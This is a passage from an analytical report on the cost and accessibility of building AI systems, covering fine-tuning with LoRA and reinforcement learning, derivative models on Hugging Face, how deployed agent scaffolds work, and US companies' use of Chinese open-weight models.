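Olmo 3.1 Think roughly matches DeepSeek's R1, released 11 months earlier, on AIME 2024, but scores 57.5 per cent on GPQA against R1's 71.5. R1 is itself now far from the frontier. K2-Horizon, a larger and newer open model from the developer IFM, with 375 billion parameters, also lags behind. It scored 37.8 on a broad index of capability in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released the same day, scored 48.6. IFM's training cost isn't known, so K2-Horizon may not have been cheap.

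For some purposes none of this matters much. Researchers can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to the text it learned from, which no leading company allows with its own models. A Swiss public body may care more about Romansh, one of the country's national languages, and about the legal status of the training data than about competition mathematics. Arcee sells to companies that want to know where a model came from and to run it on their own machines. A model of this quality can handle plenty of routine work, such as sorting documents or calling a few familiar software tools. It is a poor choice for difficult research, long programming projects or competing with someone who uses the newest models.

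Few people who just want a capable model have a reason to train one. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is free to download, is the same size as Olmo 3.1 Think and scores about ten points higher on GPQA. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a team with $3 million and no special need to control the training data would usually do better to spend the money adapting one of them.

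## Fine-tuning an existing model

Someone who adapts an existing model benefits from the pre-training its developer already paid for. A small fine-tuning job on a good open-weight model costs a few dollars in computing. Most of the expense is the time people spend preparing the data and checking whether the result is better than the original.

### The procedure

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, experimented with fine-tuning a model to work as a clinical scribe, which writes up a doctor's notes. The first step in a task like this is choosing a starting model. Larger models usually do better but cost more to train and run. The chosen model's licence also has to permit the intended use.

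Next, the builder collects examples, such as transcripts of consultations paired with the notes a careful doctor would have written, and sets some aside for testing. Training then adjusts the weights, as in pre-training, to make the correct notes more probable. It usually goes through the data one to three times.

The builder tests the fine-tuned model on the examples set aside and compares it with the original model given good written instructions. If the original model performs well enough with instructions alone, there is little reason to fine-tune. The tests should also cover other abilities, because training on a narrow task can damage them and weaken the developer's safeguards. Finally, the builder puts the model on a server where other software can use it.

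Free software handles most of the training step, so a competent programmer can get a first run working quickly. It takes more experience to tell why a run failed or whether the training examples were good.

### Learning from examples or from scores

The clinical scribe is a case of supervised fine-tuning, in which every example includes a good answer. The formula for training compute gives its cost. Ten million tokens is about 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass through them takes

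6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 at 35 per cent utilisation does that in about 3.4 hours, which costs $7 at $2 per chip-hour. Baseten's largest dataset had 30,000 examples of roughly 6,000 tokens each, and training a model of this size on it once would cost about $120.

In reinforcement learning, the builder supplies tasks and a way to score attempts. This suits tasks where a good answer is easier to check than to write, such as fixing a bug in a program that has tests. In its *LoRA Without Regret* experiments, the American AI company Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt were 2,000 tokens long, a 70-billion-parameter model would generate 640 million tokens and then train on them, which would take about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10 per cent utilisation, which is plausible for this kind of training, this would cost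 around $2,000, about 300 times as much as the supervised run.

Reinforcement learning costs more than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns much less from each token. A supervised example supplies the right token at every position, while an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single right-or-wrong score. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning provides about 1,000 times less information per token.

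| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder supplies | Tasks with good answers | Tasks and a reliable way to score attempts |
| Computing cost in the examples above | $7 | About $2,000 |
| Hardest part | Getting enough good answers | Designing a score the model can't earn by cheating |

Reinforcement learning also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Under DeepSeek's GRPO method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts at it fail, because they all score the same. The builder has to find problems the model can sometimes solve, or begin with supervised fine-tuning and switch to reinforcement learning once the model gets some answers right.

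### How LoRA saves memory

The $7 estimate assumes the model fits on the chips during training, but memory is a much bigger obstacle than computing time. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter. The weight itself takes two bytes and its latest adjustment takes two more. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past adjustments. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running the same model takes only 140 gigabytes.

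Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A language model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. *B* has 8,192 rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 8,192 columns, where *r* is the rank. If *r* is 16, *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of *A*. LoRA can therefore change every number in *W*, but only in a limited range of patterns.

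*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that *B* normally starts as all zeros and *A* as random numbers, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Most software also multiplies *BA* by a constant divided by *r*. This keeps the first changes about the same size at any rank, so the builder can change the rank without adjusting everything else.

The small matrices together make up an adapter. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, a rank-16 adapter covering every layer has about 207 million numbers and takes up 0.4 gigabytes. Only these numbers need the extra memory for training. The original weights don't change, so the builder can also store them less precisely, using four bits each instead of 16, which reduces their total size to 35 gigabytes.

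The two middle rows of this table come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its lower figure for full fine-tuning works out to eight bytes per parameter.

| Method for a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 1,120 GB | At least 14 chips of 80 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, leaner storage | 560 GB or more | At least 8 A100s |
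| LoRA, rank 16, original weights at 16 bits | 145 GB | 2 A100s |
| LoRA, original weights at 4 bits | 35 GB plus overhead | 1 chip of 80 GB |

The overhead in the last row includes about three gigabytes for training the adapter, plus memory that grows with the length of the examples. One rented data-centre chip is therefore enough to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model, and a good gaming card is enough for much smaller ones.

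LoRA also saves some computing because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the original weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, puts the compute at about 67 per cent of that for full fine-tuning. That would bring the $7 run below $5.

### Where the real cost lies

Preparing data by hand costs much more than training on it. If someone spends ten minutes writing or correcting each of the 10,000 examples in the supervised run, the work takes nearly 1,700 hours. That costs about $42,000 at $25 an hour, the rate Longpre, Akiki and colleagues paid people to label data about AI models for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Doctors would charge far more. A stronger model could write the examples for about $250 at Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million tokens, but somebody would still have to check a good sample of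 them.

The first attempt often fails or works less well than it could. A common mistake is using the wrong learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. According to Thinking Machines, LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and people who convert full fine-tuning code to LoRA often forget to change it. At $7 a run, trying 50 combinations of settings would cost only about $350, but an engineer has to set up the runs and interpret the results.

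Somebody also has to write examples for evaluating the model, and these must stay out of the training data. If the builder uses the same evaluation examples to choose the best of 50 runs and to report how good that run is, the reported result will be too high, because some runs do well partly by luck.

Once the model is in use, its owner has to pay for a server and keep it running. A draft cost analysis by Hugging Face puts the basic cost at about $500 a month for a compressed model of up to 32 billion parameters, not counting extra machines for busy periods. When a better starting model comes out, the owner also has to decide whether to switch. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so switching means training and testing again, though the training examples can be reused.

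The Hugging Face draft puts the computing cost of fine-tuning at around $10,000, compared with around $10 million for training from scratch. It adds that this can be negligible next to the cost of finding a use for the model, preparing the data and building the tests. Larger datasets, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can easily account for the difference between $7 and $10,000.

### The strongest open-weight models

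The best open-weight models have far more than 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion but uses only 16 billion of them for each token, so a pass through ten million tokens takes less compute than with the 70-billion-parameter model. But the chips have to hold all 552 billion. Even at four bits each, the weights take up 276 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 8.8 terabytes, the memory of about 110 such chips.

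Few people own hardware like that. For DeepSeek's somewhat larger V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, the Hugging Face draft estimates that buying a server able to run a compressed version costs $150,000 to $200,000. Renting one costs about $20 an hour, or $36 with less compression and newer chips. A ten-hour training job on a rented server could cost a few hundred dollars, but running the finished model continuously at $20 an hour would cost more than $14,000 a month. A builder also needs to know how to split a model across several chips, which the smaller example does not require.

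Hosted fine-tuning services provide the hardware and handle most of this engineering. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker. The customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the service does the heavy calculations on its own chips. LoRA makes this economical because it leaves the original weights unchanged. One server can hold a single copy of a large model in memory alongside many customers' adapters, and use several adapters at once. Full fine-tuning would require a separate copy of the model for each customer.

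Thinking Machines built Tinker entirely on open-weight models, according to Hugging Face (2026). Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but don't give customers the weights. Hosted fine-tuning lets a small team adapt a model it couldn't run on its own machines, but the host chooses which models and methods to offer and can turn customers away.

### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

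LoRA's low cost helps more people adapt a model well only if the results are good. In an early test, LoRA's inventors adapted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by training 37.7 million parameters and did about as well as with full fine-tuning, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

Later studies were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. Across more than 100 tasks, LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, a small model. The gap was wider for code and mathematics. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B by continuing pre-training on new text and, separately, by training on instructions with answers. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both cases, and raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instructions. A typical adapter also could not reproduce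 the weight changes made by full fine-tuning, because capturing 90 per cent of their variance took 10 to 100 times its rank.

In 2025, Thinking Machines investigated when the gap appears. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate each time so that a poor choice wouldn't skew the comparison. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and finished at about the same level. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store.

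The researchers also found that the adapter's location matters. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and many people did so. But the other main layers, which process each token separately, matter more. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapting only those layers beat adapting only the attention layers when both adapters had about 250 million numbers. This may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

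LoRA did best in reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this because scores carry little information. If each of the 320,000 attempts in the mathematics experiment provides one bit, the whole run provides 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million numbers, more than enough to store that information. However, the experiments used mathematics and fairly small models, so Thinking Machines' prediction that LoRA could reproduce a much larger DeepSeek run, with 5.3 million attempts, is an extrapolation.

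Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in these conclusions. Baseten, which also sells services to builders, got a similar result on its clinical task. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind. Biderman and colleagues' results with continued pre-training also fit the explanation, since the adapters had the most to learn there.

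LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally on a task and still produce different models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compared the resulting weights and found that LoRA introduces strong new patterns, which it calls intruder dimensions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes evidence that LoRA leaves a model closer to its original behaviour, while full fine-tuning fits the new instructions more closely. A builder who wants to add a skill without losing old ones may therefore prefer LoRA even if they can afford full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning is usually better, though much more expensive, for teaching a model a new language from billions of tokens.

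### What fine-tuning can add

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) measured the results of many people fine-tuning the same few models. They tested over 2,000 models from four families on Hugging Face, using 2,500 questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning, and looked in each family for little-used models that beat the most popular ones. The overall scores below cover all the questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

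| Family | GSM8K: best popular model | GSM8K: best little-used model | Overall: best popular model | Overall: random model | Overall: best little-used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% |

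The best fine-tunes were much better at mathematics, especially where the original was weak. The best 3-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matched the popular 7-billion-parameter one. Overall gains were small except for Mistral, whose developer had left the most room for improvement.

A model picked at random did 11 to 18 points worse overall than the best popular one. Kahana and colleagues describe most uploads as low-quality or broken. Some were probably good at a narrow task the tests didn't cover, but the result still suggests that fine-tuning a model is much easier than improving it.

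The gains at the top may be somewhat overstated. Picking the best of several hundred models on one test favours those that scored well by luck, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some people may have trained on its questions or very similar ones.

Fine-tuning can produce larger gains on narrow tasks. The Hugging Face draft lists VibeThinker, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that the Chinese company Weibo built from a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. It beat Claude Opus 4 on selected mathematics and coding tests. *iCoder-27B* is a stronger example of narrow improvement, though it hardly counts as light customisation.

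Fine-tuning is much worse at adding broad knowledge. A model can memorise facts from its fine-tuning data, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes too far in saying that LoRA changes only how a model combines what it already knows. But a few thousand examples can't replace trillions of tokens of pre-training, and a builder who adds enough text to make a real difference is moving towards the conditions where LoRA performs worst.

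### Counting the derivatives

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Many of them are derivatives of other people's models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's in an August report quoted by Constellation Research. People had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The count depends heavily on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen.

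Counts of derivative models include more than fine-tuned models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that derivatives also include compressed copies, separate adapters and merges of several models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct descendants, including five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies, which take no training to make.

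Compression may account for much of the recent growth. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers, grew by 464 per cent, while those associated with the main training libraries grew by about 16 per cent. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These groups' work lets people run models on ordinary machines, but it is weak evidence of how many people can train one.

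Few of the models get much use. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that far more models had over 200 downloads in 2025, 851,000 out of 1.88 million. New uploads alone can't explain the difference, so the two counts must use different methods. Both show that use is highly concentrated, and in the earlier data 2,875 models made up almost half of all downloads. Within the Qwen2.5 3B family, Kahana and colleagues found that the two official versions accounted for over 80 per cent of downloads.

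Quality explains only part of this. Users have no easy way to find the good fine-tunes, and over 90 per cent of the little-used models that Kahana and colleagues identified as outstanding lacked documentation of their particular strengths. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of derivatives had automatically generated documentation.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use because they record requests for files, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. One small model for comparing texts, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Automated systems fetch some models repeatedly without using them, while a company can download a model once and serve a million customers.

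Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads to reduce clutter. A growing share of the rest come from five model families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's models and DeepSeek. Even where thousands of people fine-tune models, most start from the work of a few developers. None of these figures includes the fine-tuned models that companies keep private, which may be the most widely used commercially.

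## How deployed AI agents are built

Most of the agents that researchers examined in 2025 ran on models whose weights the builders had not changed. These builders worked on the scaffold, the software around the model.

### The loop in one small example

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints about missing parcels. The agent has three tools, which find an order, track a parcel and send a replacement. A customer writes that order 4417 has not arrived.

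1. The scaffold puts together the builder's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message, and sends all of this text to the model.
2. The model outputs a request to use the order tool with the number 4417.
3. The scaffold looks up the order in the shop's database and finds a $40 lamp, posted 12 days ago.
4. The scaffold adds the request and the result to the text and sends everything to the model again.
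5. The model outputs a request to track the parcel. The scaffold contacts the courier's system, which lists the parcel as lost, and adds that to the text.
6. The model outputs a request for a replacement. The builder has set a limit of $50 for replacements without staff approval, so the scaffold checks the price and places the order.
7. The model outputs a message to the customer and no tool request. The scaffold sends the message and stops.

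The builder would also cap the number of model calls, perhaps at ten, after which the scaffold stops and passes the case to a staff member.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the research team behind the coding tool Cursor, writes the model's part in this loop as a probability:

π(*aᵢ* | *x*, *a*₁, *y*₁, …, *aᵢ₋₁*, *yᵢ₋₁*)

Here *x* is the task, each *a* is an action (one or more tool requests) and each *y* is the result of that action. The model, π, assigns a probability to every possible next action given everything so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same complaint can lead to different steps on different days.

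The model keeps no memory between calls, which is why the scaffold has to send the whole text again each time. If the first text has *p* tokens and each step adds *k* more, then over *T* calls the model has to process

input tokens = *T* × *p* + *k* × *T*(*T* − 1) ÷ 2

If the first call sends the model 2,000 tokens and each later call resends the earlier text plus 1,000 more, ten calls take 65,000 tokens in total and 100 calls take about 5.2 million. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, but a long task can still cost far more than a short one. Its text can also exceed the amount the model can handle at once. To deal with this limit, Cursor's researchers trained their model to summarise its own earlier work and continue from the summary.

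The loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. In the shop's case, the builder also writes the instructions, the three tools, the $50 rule and the stopping rule. The model interprets the complaint, selects a tool, fills in the order number and writes a sensible reply, work that would be very hard to program by hand.

Rules work better in the code than in the instructions. The model might not follow a $50 limit that appeared only in its instructions. Because the scaffold checks the price, a $500 replacement can't go out without approval, whatever the model outputs. The choice of tools matters just as much. Cursor's agent has only a few tools, but it can use them to edit files, run commands and search the web, which lets it do almost anything a programmer could do from a keyboard.

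### What 20 teams built

The best evidence on how organisations build their own agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere held 30- to 90-minute interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full production and six were running a pilot with real users. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

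The interviews covered work as varied as insurance claims, car voice assistants, chemical data and software repair. The teams had made these choices:

| Choice | Teams out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Existing model with no weight tuning | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, always or for some clients | 5 |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Closed model | 17 |
| Open-weight model | 3 |
| Scaffold written in-house | 17 |
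| Scaffold from an outside framework | 3 |
| Mostly fixed sequence of tasks | 16 |

Of the five teams that fine-tuned models, only two did so consistently, and four combined their fine-tuned models with unmodified ones. The team using reinforcement learning worked on biomedical research.

Two teams said they didn't fine-tune because existing models already did what they needed. Others said fine-tuning takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Builders usually tried the strongest models they could get and kept whichever did best on their task. The price of a strong model hardly mattered to them, because it was tiny compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the agent saved.

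Some teams fine-tuned because their work depended on knowledge particular to one business, or because a large client had suitable training data. Speed may be another reason, since three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had fine-tuned a model. Teams chose open-weight models when they had so many requests that a closed model would cost too much, or when regulations barred them from sending sensitive data to an outside company.

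A builder who never changes a model's weights can still become tied to that model. Teams adjust their instructions, scaffold and tests to suit how one model behaves, and switching to a newer model can then break the agent even if the newer model is better overall. For this reason, some teams kept an old model running alongside the new one.

### How light the customisation is

The builders of these agents make few changes to the model itself. Just over half of the surveyed systems had instructions of under 500 tokens, which is less than a page. About an eighth had more than 10,000, often because the builders kept adding rules and exceptions as problems came up. People wrote most of the instructions by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9 per cent of systems used software that improves instructions automatically.

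Building a deployed agent can take a lot of labour. Someone has to connect it to old company systems, decide what it may do and find out whether it works. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes some teams that spent months collecting and labelling data for their tests. Fifteen of the 20 teams studied had no formal set of test tasks and relied on comparisons in live use or on feedback from users and experts. A programming agent can check its code by running tests, but a team whose agent handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval arrives late.

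Because reliability was their biggest problem, builders also restricted their agents severely. One insurance agent always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, and can vary its approach only within each task. In the survey, 68 per cent of systems took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents only read data, and three let them act only in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

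These restrictions make typical deployed agents a poor guide to what their models can do. The same model with broader tools and no step limit might do much more, and removing the limit takes no model training and hardly any computing skill.

### Whether the code is borrowed too

Builders can also use a ready-made scaffold for an agent. Frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI supply the loop, connections to common models and memory storage, so the builder has less code to write.

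The evidence that teams use other people's code is weaker than the evidence that they use other people's models. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 teams had written their own scaffold and called the model directly. In the survey, only 29 people answered the question about frameworks. Of those, 61 per cent used an outside framework, with LangChain and its companion LangGraph the most common at 25 per cent.

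The two results may describe different stages of a project. Two of the interviewed teams had built their prototypes with a framework and replaced it before full deployment. Teams wanted code that fitted their own data and systems, and some had security policies that ruled out certain outside libraries. Several also found the basic loop so simple that a large framework caused more trouble than it saved. Established teams therefore commonly write their own scaffold, but doing so doesn't seem to be much of a barrier.

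Even a team with its own scaffold can use parts written by others. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, lets a builder reuse an existing connector for a calendar or a database, for example. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their index supported the protocol.

### Finished products and no-code builders

Staufer and colleagues studied products that a customer can start using without software engineering. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could carry out broad, loosely specified tasks and had either a large audience or an important developer. For each product, they recorded 45 pieces of information from public documents, websites and demonstrations, as of the end of 2025.

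| Type of product | Number | Examples | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus AI | Type a request and follow the work |
| Browser agent | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | Type a request, and the agent operates web pages or a device |
| Business workflow platform | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce | Set up an agent that later runs by itself |

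Almost all of the 30 products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because only the frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine products let customers choose between models from several providers, which makes it easier to switch suppliers but doesn't add new ones.

Twenty-three of the products were fully closed, and the scaffold code of the other seven was public. Whether the scaffold is public is separate from whether the model is open. For example, OpenAI published the scaffold of its coding agent Codex, but Codex runs on OpenAI's own models.

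Eight of the 13 business platforms let customers design an agent on a visual canvas, a screen where they connect boxes with lines. The shop owner in the example could place a box for a new complaint, connect it to a box containing instructions for the model, and connect that to the order database. The platform supplies the loop, the tools and access to a model. Many platforms also have an AI assistant that helps with the design, so the owner might only have to describe the agent in ordinary language.

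An agent that takes little skill to design can still act with a lot of freedom. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose agents could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and run without human involvement. By default, a person must approve the actions of HubSpot's Breeze, but the user can turn this off for agents that run in the background. These agents mostly work inside the company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside it.

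HubSpot, which provides the platform, can't foresee every way its customers will use such an agent, and the customers can't inspect the model.

### How far the two studies can be trusted

Neither study took a random sample. *Measuring Agents in Production* started with large technology companies in the researchers' professional network, then widened the search. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and companies with strict secrecy policies could refuse to take part. The survey reached people through AI events, an online course and social networks, and every question was optional. The result that 59 per cent of systems use more than one model, for instance, comes from 22 answers.

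The numbers would be imprecise even if the 20 teams had been a random sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 85 per cent for the share using untuned models, and from about 64 to 95 per cent for the share using closed models. The researchers present the study as qualitative evidence, not as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is.

Staufer and colleagues chose products for their prominence. A product qualified if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth $1 billion or had a recognised place in the field. They left out agents that companies use only internally and those made for a single field such as law, which are the agents most likely to run on a specially trained model. They relied on what companies had made public. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only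 four companies offered substantial comments.

In both samples, most builders relied on closed models from a few American companies. This agreement is more convincing because the studies have different gaps in coverage. Private, specialised agents were absent from the index but were the subject of most of the interviews. However, neither study weighted its results by how much people use each agent, and both stopped collecting data at the end of 2025.

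### Personal agents and Chinese models in 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own devices, became widely known at the start of 2026. By April, large Chinese technology companies were holding workshops to help people install it, according to Fortune (2026), and local governments were subsidising "one-person companies" that build businesses on AI agents. Demand for the workshops suggests that many people wanted their own agent but found it hard to set up.

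An open-source agent gives its user far more control than one set up through a form on a business platform. The user can read the code, change the tools and remove the checks. But installing a scaffold does not create a new model, so OpenClaw's popularity makes it more common to use other people's code and does not weaken the case that agents run on other people's models.

A bigger change is that American companies have begun to build on Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation of three of these companies, based on company documents, written answers and briefings.

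Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, since $5,000 would rent one chip for three and a half months at $2 an hour.

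In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports the committees' finding that companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Fortune (2026) listed July prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If each of Airbnb's summaries had 300 tokens, a day's output would cost $3,750 at Fable's price and $65 at V4-Pro's. Airbnb runs its own copies and pays neither price, but the gap helps explain why a company with so many routine requests would look beyond the strongest models, while a team whose agent saves a doctor an hour has much less reason to.

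Companies can also split the work by difficulty. DoorDash's technology chief told Fortune that the company uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in coding. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its spending on AI by moving more employees to Kimi and to Z.ai's GLM models.

None of this shows how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees called their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb's chief executive had already talked publicly about using Qwen before the investigation began. The two chairmen want the government to support American open models, so they have a reason to stress how far Chinese ones have spread. According to the report, Chinese models also accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but that figure doesn't show how often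 companies choose an open model over a closed one. However, an issue brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute not involved in the investigation, also says that Chinese open-weight models have become "unavoidable" in global competition.

Better data will be hard to get. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include either company. A company can also rename a downloaded model and put it inside another product.

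The House cases weaken the finding that agents rely on GPT, Claude and Gemini. They do less to weaken the finding that agents rely on models trained by other developers, because Airbnb and DoorDash still started with such models. Companies now have more of these developers to choose from, including some in China. Switching may also be easier than the warnings about dependence imply. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to a different model almost immediately.

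### Product companies that train their own models

Anysphere, which makes Cursor and is the third company in the House investigation, did much more than lightly customise an existing model. It built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Anysphere's researchers had compared several possible starting models on their knowledge of code and their cost to run.

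They then continued pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. If that took a trillion tokens, it would have cost about $300,000 at the prices used earlier for training runs. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that this stage helps because a model that predicts code better also does better after reinforcement learning. The team had first checked this on a smaller Qwen model.

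For the reinforcement learning, Anysphere simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools that customers' agents use. It rewarded the model for correct, concise code and penalized bad habits such as leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished. The team used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model, rather than LoRA. Few builders could copy this approach because it requires many chips, a research team and detailed knowledge of what programmers ask for.

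Anysphere reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and considers that score comparable to those of leading systems. Its successor, Composer 2.5, used the same base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, at $2.50 per million output tokens. As with *iCoder-27B*, further training of someone else's model was enough to come close to the leading coding systems.

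Customers did not learn from Anysphere that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. The House committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the model. The Wire China (2025) reported that some users had linked SWE-1.5, a coding model from the start-up Cognition, to Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Zhipu would not comment and Cognition did not reply, so the link remains speculative. Anyone who counts agents from public documents, as Staufer and colleagues did, could mistake such a product for one built on the company's own model.

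Anysphere began working with SpaceXAI in April 2026 to speed up its model training, and in August SpaceX completed its purchase of the company for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger models. Anysphere already had a popular product, good data and a capable research team, but it still turned to one of the few companies with a frontier-sized supply of chips, though the price alone might have persuaded the owners to sell.

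## How many people can use each route, and how fast the number grows

Nobody publishes a count of the people who could build an AI system by each of the five routes, so the table below gives this report's own estimates, in powers of ten (10³ is a thousand and 10⁶ a million). It counts organisations that could assemble the money, chips and staff, and people who could do one of the main technical jobs, whoever pays for it. Each row includes the rows above it, because a team that can train a frontier model can also fine-tune a small one.

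| Route | Organisations | People with the skill | Money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a frontier model | 10⁰–10¹ | 10³–10⁴ | $10¹⁰ or more a year |
| 2. Train a near-frontier model with less compute | 10¹–10² | 10³–10⁵ | $10⁸–10⁹ a year |
| 3. Train a smaller model from scratch | 10²–10⁴ | 10⁴–10⁶ | $10⁵–10⁷ per model |
| 4. Fine-tune an existing model | 10⁴–10⁶ | 10⁵–10⁷ | $10¹–10⁶ per model |
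| 5. Build an agent around an existing model | 10⁶–10⁸ | 10⁷–10⁹ | $10¹–10⁵ per agent |

### Where the numbers come from

For route 1, estimates of the number of frontier developers range from three (Amodei) to ten (Ball and Ramakrishnan). If five companies each have 300 to 1,000 people in core research and engineering, 1,500 to 5,000 people do this work. The cost of this route is what Anthropic was spending on research computing in early 2026, almost $20 billion a year.

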